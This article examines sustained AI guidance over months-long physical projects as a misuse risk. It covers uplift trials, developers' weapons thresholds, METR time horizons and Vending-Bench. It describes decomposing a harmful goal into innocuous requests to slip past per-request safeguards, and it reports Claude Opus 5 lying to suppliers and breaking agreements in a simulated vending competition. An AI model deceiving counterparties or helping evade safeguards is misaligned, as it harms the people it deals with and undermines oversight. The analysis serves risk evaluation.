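# Long-horizon project scaffolding as a misuse risk, and how it is evaluated

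## What is long-horizon project scaffolding?

Long-horizon project scaffolding is help that an AI system gives over the weeks or months of a physical project. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The help may cover planning, buying, building, finding out what went wrong and trying again. People use it for furniture, radios and school science projects. It concerns AI safety because someone building a weapon goes through the same steps, and each request may look harmless.

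AI researchers also use "scaffolding" to mean the software around a model, such as its tools, search functions and workflows. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* when they list the conditions most likely to make a model useful to a wrongdoer. In "long-horizon project scaffolding", the word means the support a person receives over time, whatever software supplies it.

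### A greenhouse in four months

Suppose a beginner who has never wired a circuit wants a greenhouse that waters and ventilates itself. In early March, she describes her garden and budget to an AI model and asks for a plan. The model asks a few questions about frost and outdoor power, then proposes a small frame, a soil moisture sensor, a pump, a motor for the roof vent and a cheap controller board to run them. It suggests starting with the watering system because the seedlings will need that first.

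Buying the parts takes until early April. The controller in the plan is out of stock, so she asks whether another one will work with the same sensor, and it will. She picks the cheapest moisture sensor on the list. Building takes the next six weeks. She photographs the wiring every few days and copies over a control program that the model writes.

In the last week of May she finds the beds flooded and half the seedlings dead, because the pump has run all night. The model's first suggestion is a fault in the control program, and she loses two evenings checking it. Then she uploads a picture of the sensor and a log of its readings. The picture shows corroded metal, and the log shows the soil apparently getting drier while the pump was running. A corroded sensor of this type can report dry soil however wet the soil is, so the controller never switched the pump off. The new plan has a sensor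 with no exposed metal and a rule that stops the pump after ten minutes whatever the reading, and the greenhouse is working by the end of June.

No single reply gave her enough to build it. She could have found most of the answers one at a time on a hobby forum, but it would have been harder to find someone who connected a flood in May with a cheap part from April and then reworked the rest of the plan around the replacement. The first guess was wrong, however, and bad advice wastes time and is hard for a beginner to recognise. *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026) documents this problem among people with visual impairments who built their own assistive devices from a kit of sensor and sound modules. Their AI assistant sometimes described features that the kit did not have, and three participants could not tell why their solutions failed. One of them had read that the sound module would give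 regular temperature updates, though it could not speak a reading.

### Answers, agents, sessions and accounts

Unlike a single answer, sustained guidance carries earlier decisions forward and changes them when the project runs into trouble. It can also vary in whether the user or the assistant starts the exchange. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), which draws on interviews with scientists about AI help in hands-on work, separates passive assistance, which waits for a question, from proactive assistance, which offers alerts and suggestions unprompted. Some of the scientists disliked proactive assistance, and one would have preferred a robot that raised its hand or flashed until she touched it. In the greenhouse, passive help began after the flood, whereas a proactive system with access to the sensor log might have sent a warning within the first hour.

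So far the model has only advised, and the beginner has done everything else, but an AI agent can also act. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran's review of AI and biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes an agent as a language model joined to a memory system and a set of tools, able to debug its own work and to choose and carry out the next step. An agent could have ordered the substitute controller, loaded the control program and read the log every morning, but the beginner would still have had to bolt the frame together. Teran writes that even advanced laboratories with robots typically need a human operator's physical help.

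The difference between advising and acting matters for both accidents and misuse, but for different reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that a person can review a text before anything happens, while an agent's mistakes may take effect before anyone can intervene. In deliberate misuse, the wrongdoer is the one reviewing the text, so that review offers little protection. Agents matter for misuse because they reduce the skill and labour the wrongdoer needs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the distinctive danger of automated research is that one system combines technical knowledge with planning, procurement and physical execution.

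A session is one continuous conversation or agent run. The model starts each session afresh unless it has a memory feature or the user supplies notes. An account is the customer record that holds all of a user's sessions with a provider. The greenhouse might take forty sessions on one account. The session from late May includes a pump, a photograph and a log, but someone who read only that session couldn't be sure what the pump was for. They would need to read the account's sessions together to see its purpose. A project can also span more than one account.

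Almost everything the beginner asked is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, and so is most of the knowledge a long project requires. A question about a faulty sensor reads the same whatever the sensor is attached to. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats an AI system's capability as neutral in value until someone's intentions and actions make it risky. That is reasonable for pumps and sensors, but less convincing for the small body of knowledge that has hardly any peaceful use, which a developer can block without asking about anyone's intentions.

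### What a misuse evaluation measures

Because so much of the help is ordinary, a list of alarming things a model can write does not establish how dangerous it is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a gate and a ladder to show what else matters. The gate is the point at which a given harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder represents what the actor already has, such as money, materials, equipment and trained people, and AI may add some rungs. The same model can therefore bring a well-equipped organisation up to the gate but leave a novice far below it.

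An evaluation has to establish what the model can do, what a person achieves with it, and what remains possible once safeguards are on. Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. The answers can differ widely. A model may correctly diagnose a corroded sensor in a test but give no useful help to a beginner who doesn't think to send a photograph. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, notes in its classification of biological tests that many evaluations take place after a model's training but before its safeguards are in place. Separate safeguard evaluations then check what still gets through. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, adds that measuring a model's maximum ability may require giving participants a version without safeguards. A high score from that version shows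 how much the safeguards have to block, not what an ordinary customer could obtain.

The usual name for what a person gains is uplift: how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. The comparison with other resources is essential, since the beginner already had search engines and hobby forums. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI),

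where the people without AI keep their web search and other common tools. If 20 of 100 beginners finish the greenhouse with the internet alone and 30 of 100 finish with AI as well, U is 1.5. A value of 1 means no gain. If nobody finishes without AI and somebody finishes with it, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

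The ratio has to be reported with the raw counts because it can mislead on its own. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 4 and a rise from 20 to 80 both give a U of 4, though the second produces twenty times as many additional greenhouses. In a small trial, one lucky success against none gives a U of infinity.

Organisations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND applies the term to any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to describe improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer, because some of these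 studies find that AI access does not improve people's performance.

Evaluators use several kinds of test. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, for instance 200 problems in garden electronics. It is cheap to run, repeatable, and useful for comparing models. A stage test covers only one part of a project, such as drawing up the parts list or diagnosing the flood from a photograph and a log. It can be a benchmark or involve human participants. The Frontier Model Forum divides its biological evaluations by stage, with separate categories for acquiring materials and for building.

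An uplift trial compares people given AI with people given only other resources. For the greenhouse, researchers might recruit 200 beginners, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI model, let everyone use the internet, and count the working greenhouses after four months. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute a difference between the groups to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third arm in which the AI works alone, to show whether the human contributes anything beyond passing on its output. That arm makes more sense for a written plan than for a greenhouse, which requires physical work.

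Benchmarks alone predict real effects poorly, as Paskov and colleagues note, partly because many leave out the user and the surroundings. Trials are slow and expensive, and most are far shorter than a real project. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants worked at a computer and had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Thirteen hours is long for a test, but it is a small part of a four-month project and leaves out setbacks such as delivery delays, corrosion and dead seedlings. If hardly anyone finishes a longer trial, counting finishers reveals little. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends measuring success at several points, so that a trial of the whole project also shows where people got stuck.

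The results depend on whom the researchers recruit. Evaluations usually assume either a novice, who has little or no training in the field, or an expert, who already has the skills and may gain speed or fill a gap. An electrician might have suspected the sensor at once and used the model only to write the control program faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over which group harmful capabilities mainly help. Interviewees for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that skill with AI strongly affects results. For example, a participant may not realise that a chatbot accepts photographs of a failed experiment. An experienced electrician can be a novice with AI, so researchers who recruit only by subject knowledge will overlook this difference.

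### Why most of the evidence comes from biology

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them. Six of the studies concerned biology, more than any other field. One reason is the scale of the possible harm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Many developers' capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards, also cover biology. The field has also attracted funding. According to *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, are funding a large laboratory study of non-experts.

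Biological skills can also be tested with safe substitutes. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, and even studying how AI helps with weapons could breach national security laws or international treaties. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they often use harmless proxy tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Chemistry has proxies too, such as synthesizing medicines, but chemical risk has received less attention than biological risk. One exception is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a trial across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. It found uplift below its threshold of concern overall, slightly above it for radiological questions, and least worrying in biology, so the most studied field may not be the one where AI helps most.

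Findings from biology will not transfer directly to other projects. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, know-how that people usually gain through practice or from colleagues. A language model can do much more of the work itself in a project whose hardest part is control software.

Outside biology, Aguirre, van Soest and Sperisen applied the uplift method to hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. In *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues tested models over several exchanges on romance scams, impersonation of executives and identity theft. Unlike hacking and fraud, conventional weapons involve building something, and evidence about them is recent. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*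 (2026) reports tests in which models wrote and revised flight software for simulated drones. The company acknowledges that simulation cannot replace hardware testing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases of actual use connected with conventional weapons. In four, people used the company's model Claude to develop software or specifications for weapons systems. The other two concerned procurement and intelligence gathering, and in one of those someone sourced dual-use goods for Russian defence customers. Unlike trials, such cases show real people with real aims. But they cover only activity that the company detected and chose to publish, and they have no comparison group, so any estimate of uplift depends on the investigators' judgement of what the same people would have managed without AI.

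## Should it be a separate category of misuse risk?

AI developers mostly sort misuse by the harm it could cause, with separate categories for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and so on. Long-horizon project scaffolding doesn't fit neatly into such a list because it is a form of help that could contribute to several of those harms. A developer worried about it could write a separate capability threshold for sustained guidance, or treat the guidance as one of the ways a model could reach existing thresholds.

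In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he worries about more than static knowledge. He fears that a model could walk a person of average ability through a complicated process that would otherwise go wrong. It could help debug the process much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer, but over weeks or months. The passage is about biological weapons, and he does not propose a category for extended guidance.

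The International AI Safety Report 2026 also places AI help for weapons projects under biological and chemical risks. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on that part of the report, quotes the report's description of AI agents that combine several abilities, operate laboratory equipment and carry research from literature review to data analysis. Those agents work for scientists, whereas Amodei has in mind an untrained person doing the work by hand.

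### Ten stages and a second chance

The case for a separate category starts from the fact that a physical project fails if any necessary stage fails. Take a project with ten abstract stages. Suppose that someone with AI help has an 80% chance of completing each one, and that the outcome of one stage has no bearing on the next. The chance of finishing is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. An evaluator who tested the stages one at a time would see 80% on every test, though almost nine projects in ten would fail. Perfect help with a single stage would change little. If one stage became certain and the other nine stayed at 80%, the chance of finishing would rise only to 13%.

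Now allow one retry at each stage, and suppose that the second attempt has the same 80% chance whatever went wrong the first time. A stage then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Each stage succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance of finishing is 0.96^10, or about 66%. In general, with n stages, a chance p of success per attempt and up to r retries at each stage,

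chance of finishing = [1 − (1 − p)^(r + 1)]^n.

First instructions would have to be extremely good to have the same effect as retries. If every first attempt succeeded 90% of the time instead of 80%, with no retries, only 35% of projects would reach the end. Projects that succeed in the one-retry example use fewer than two retries on average. In the greenhouse, one correct diagnosis in late May saved all the work the beginner had done since March. A model that wrote excellent plans but could not explain the flood would have been far less useful to her. Evaluators therefore have reason to weigh recovery from failure as heavily as the first set of instructions.

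### When the second attempt repeats the first

The jump from 11% to 66% depends on the generous assumption that a second attempt's chance of success is independent of the first attempt's result. If the model repeats wrong advice, the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. For example, if the greenhouse beginner had kept checking her control program, as the model first suggested, the corroded sensor would still have flooded the beds.

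To see how much this matters, divide the failures into two kinds. Some come from bad luck, and each further attempt has the usual 80% chance of overcoming them. The rest come from wrong advice that the model repeats, and no number of attempts overcomes them. If s is the share of failures that come from repeated wrong advice, a stage with one retry succeeds with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − s) × 0.8.

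| Share of failures from repeated wrong advice | Each stage, one retry | Whole project, one retry | Whole project, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 66% | approaches 100% |
| A quarter | 92% | 43% | 60% |
| Half | 88% | 28% | 35% |
| Three quarters | 84% | 17% | 20% |
| All | 80% | 11% | 11% |

When wrong advice causes half of the failures, one retry per stage raises the chance of finishing to 28%, and unlimited retries add only seven percentage points. Real retries also take money, materials and weeks of time, so few people could make many of them.

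New information can break the pattern, as when the beginner's photograph and sensor log gave the model grounds to abandon its first diagnosis. A troubleshooting test that scores only the first answer will miss a model's ability to revise its diagnosis, and a test that allows retries without new evidence may understate it. A more informative measure is how often a model drops a wrong explanation once the results contradict it. A model that rarely does this could score well on single questions and still give poor guidance over a four-month project.

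### Harm that appears in no single exchange

The other argument for a separate category is that safeguards may miss this kind of misuse. Most of the questions in a long project are dual-use, so someone with a harmful goal may never need to ask an alarming one. Researchers use the term "decomposition" for deliberately spreading a harmful goal over requests that each look harmless.

Many existing safeguards work on something smaller than a project. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes protections for models that could help with known biological or chemical weapons, including classifiers that screen what users type and what the model writes. The company also controls which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, and it looks for jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into giving help it should refuse) using outside testers, rewards for reported flaws and threat intelligence.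 These measures make sense against a person who asks for something forbidden, but they have less to detect when every request is acceptable by itself. A category for sustained guidance would push developers to state what they do at the account level.

A project that takes months also gives a company months to notice the misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique of OpenAI's rules, rates biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, on the grounds that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does. For a long project, this reasoning holds only if someone connects the sessions while the work is under way. It doesn't apply to models that people can download and run themselves, because the developer sees none of the sessions.

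### What the current thresholds cover

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, call them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

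CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it when a well-resourced team can use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests that the team would have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, that there would be perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and that the consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of thresholds. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would allow. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. In its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind asks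 whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

| Threshold | User | Outcome | Duration or sustained help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known chemical or biological weapon | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological weapon | "End-to-end", with no length of time |
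| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical threat | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone | Novel threat, or a full cycle without human intervention | Full cycle, with no length of time |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Not mentioned |

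The term "end-to-end" comes closest to long-horizon scaffolding, but it describes how much of the project the help covers. A model could give end-to-end help in a single document written in an afternoon or over a year of conversations.

OpenAI does mention duration in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The tiers for cyberattacks refer to long-running campaigns. The tiers for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model, refer to models that operate autonomously for extended periods. For weapons, OpenAI's examples at the level equivalent to High are help similar to direct contact with an expert, and information that allows successful troubleshooting. Both fit the greenhouse beginner's experience, but OpenAI attaches no period of time to them.

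OpenAI's thresholds therefore include duration only when the AI acts, not when a person acts on its advice. The same division appears in the *Preparedness Framework*'s Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting full thresholds. One of these, Long-range Autonomy, is a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions that realises a High threat without a human directing it. Someone who spends four months following a model's suggestions falls outside that definition because the person is directing the work. OpenAI's planned response also concerns misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and has little to do with customers who mean harm.

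The wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic has already revised CB-2 once this year, in May, and said the change was meant to more closely track the threat it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026).

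### Where the leading models stand

The lower thresholds no longer distinguish the leading models. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, though it held its view on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Later that month, it also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

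In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The model is available in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

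OpenAI's most recent decision is similar for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both models are High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical for cybersecurity. He doubts that either deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't sure. SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capabilities.

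These decisions limit what a new category could achieve. The leading models already require biological safeguards, so a threshold for sustained guidance would hardly change which of them are protected. It could, however, change what the safeguards must withstand, and it could cover projects unrelated to biology or chemistry, such as the conventional weapons in Anthropic's published misuse cases.

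### The case for leaving the categories alone

Opponents of a new category can point out that a threshold based on an outcome already covers every route to it. If a model enables a novice to complete a known weapon, it has crossed CB-1 whether the help took one session or two hundred. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products. An argument that left out users who work over many sessions would not meet that standard. Anthropic expects to meet it, though it gives no guarantee. If the threshold's wording were unclear, a developer could add a phrase about help sustained over months, which is far less work than building a new category.

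The reply is that an outcome threshold can be too vague to settle the matter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the ten-stage example, the same 80% success rate at each stage gives an 11% chance of finishing if the model can't help someone recover from a failure, and a 66% chance if it can. Both fit the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance". A developer that tests only first attempts could therefore misjudge whether a model meets its own threshold.

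Outcome thresholds also leave out smaller harms. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A months-long project to build a conventional weapon could kill several people and stay below both thresholds. However, the opponents have the better answer here, because a developer concerned about conventional weapons can add them to its list or lower its threshold. A duration threshold would address these weapons only indirectly, and it would miss any that someone built in a weekend.

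They also argue that stage tests already measure the abilities involved. Evaluators can test planning, acquiring, building and troubleshooting separately, and a model that is poor at all of them is unlikely to be good at the whole project.

That reasoning can rule out danger but measures it poorly. Suppose 100 people attempt ten stages and 80 pass each stage. If the same 80 people pass every time, 80 finish the project. If different people fail at each stage, possibly nobody finishes. Stage scores of 80% therefore allow any completion rate from zero to 80%, and the figure of 11% follows only if the stages are independent. A mistake in one stage can also cause a failure in a later one. The greenhouse beginner's cheap sensor would have passed a purchasing test in April, but it flooded the beds in May. Only a trial that follows the same people through a whole job, as the research group Active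 Site attempted with novices in a laboratory, can show the actual completion rate.

Developers can run longer tests without creating a separate category, and OpenAI has begun to. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exercise by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, interpreted data and had to recover from its own mistakes, with no further steering once a run began.

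That is close to a test of a whole project, and it falls under the existing biological category. But the model worked alone in a well-equipped simulated facility, so the exercise does not measure how far an untrained person would get with the same model as an adviser. Turner also quotes OpenAI as admitting that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on the task.

The last objection is that a separate category could weaken accountability. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves a threat model for each main category and recommends safeguards for it. If sustained guidance had its own category, a months-long biological project would fall under two, and the biology and guidance teams might each assume the other was watching for it. A company could also announce that a model was below the threshold for sustained guidance while saying less about its High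 rating in biology.

Supporters can reply that OpenAI already has cross-cutting categories and links them to its main ones by rule. Once a model is High or Critical in any main category, the framework's entry for Long-range Autonomy calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. A similar rule for misuse could require evidence that the safeguards on any model at High or CB-1 hold up over a project spread across many sessions. The people responsible for the weapons threshold would remain responsible for it and would also have to provide this evidence.

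### A test from OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's framework includes a way to decide between these positions. A risk becomes a Tracked Category, with its own thresholds and safeguards, only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, and evaluations must be able to measure a capability that closely tracks that harm. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

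Sustained guidance meets several of these criteria only because the project ends in a weapon. The same kind of help with a greenhouse harms nobody, so severity and irreversibility belong to the outcome. The comparison with 2021 is easier to satisfy, because few novices with a harmful aim could then have found an expert willing to answer questions for months. The case is weakest on measurement, because scores on individual stages barely narrow the estimated completion rate for the whole project, and there is no agreement on what result in the multi-week simulation would be concerning.

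Under those rules, long-horizon scaffolding belongs among the Research Categories, next to Long-range Autonomy, with a requirement that ties it to the existing weapons thresholds. This would address the strongest argument for a separate category, that safeguards and tests are applied to parts of a project rather than the whole. Giving scaffolding its own threshold would require a test whose score predicts how many people finish their projects.

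## How long can AI models keep a project on track?

The best-known measure of how much a model can do by itself is its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. A time horizon can't be compared directly with the length of a four-month project, because it measures hours of skilled work at a computer rather than calendar time. The greenhouse took four months largely because parts were slow to arrive and the beginner had other things to do. If its forty sessions lasted fifteen minutes each, the model's share of the project came to ten hours.

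### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts by timing people on a set of computer tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

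The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR checks the runs for cheating. To summarise the results it fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards near-certain failure on the longest. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × log₂(t ÷ h))),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. Take an imaginary model with h at 10 hours and b at 0.6. The curve predicts success on 65% of five-hour tasks and 35% of twenty-hour tasks. It crosses 80% at about two hours, which is the model's 80% time horizon.

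On the same curve, a 99% success rate corresponds to a task of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the example shows how a model with a long 50% horizon can be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about ten hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people METR times are as new to each task as an outside contractor would be, so an employee who knew the project might need far less time. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different workers could share them out. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about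 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would have helped only with the mixed group. Retries in the ten-stage example had a similar limit, since they could not overcome wrong advice that the model kept repeating.

### The figures for 2026

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Five weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours according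 to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR warned in that update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The January 2026 set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models fail relatively few of the tasks. When a model passes almost everything, METR can't tell at what task length its success rate would start to fall. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even for typical results METR (2026) puts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks at about a factor of two in either direction.

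The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. Cotra reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

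Even if AI time horizons double steadily, the difficulty of the tasks models can complete may not rise steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Metavert projects that models will complete month-long tasks by mid-2027, but that assumes the trend continues well beyond the longest task in METR's January set.

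*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models have to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It cautions that other work may not have seen the same gains.

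### Results from inside the companies

Data from real work point to shorter horizons. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. OpenAI calls this pattern a "jagged frontier" in *Research acceleration* (2026), the November post that the figures come from.

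In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasters have taken METR's chart too literally. Naam compared company data with estimates of how the same models would score on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures for early September imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

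The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the benchmark time horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability, and because some of the tasks that employees give agents may be impossible. The direction of the gap is better supported, since OpenAI reported it too. METR had also already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

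OpenAI has given a more optimistic description. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A model that finishes fewer than half of its four-hour tasks alone may manage several days of work if someone notices when it goes wrong.

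### A simulated year in business

METR's tasks end within hours, but some failures appear only after a long run of decisions. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built Vending-Bench to look for these failures. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, company co-founder Petersson (2026) says the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can keep making coherent decisions over time.

Backlund and Petersson's original 2025 paper found that every model broke down in some runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or fell into long loops of irrelevant messages from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not cluster around the time the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) filled up, so running out of memory was not an obvious explanation.

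*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, is harder. According to Epoch AI's description, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. It must find suppliers, negotiate with them, set prices, manage stock and cope with disruptions. Some suppliers are adversarial, and deliveries can arrive late. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day.

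Newer models can keep a simulated vending business going. In summer 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines and let them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

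These failures differ from those of 2025, when models lost track of the business. Claude Opus 5 pursued profit throughout the year, including by dishonest means. This is good evidence that a current model can keep pursuing a goal through thousands of steps. It is weaker evidence of how a model would fare with real suppliers, who can check references, refuse to deal with a stranger or sue.

### A real shop

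For Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for about a month. Claude could search the web, write to suppliers, change prices, keep notes and chat with customers, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shop.

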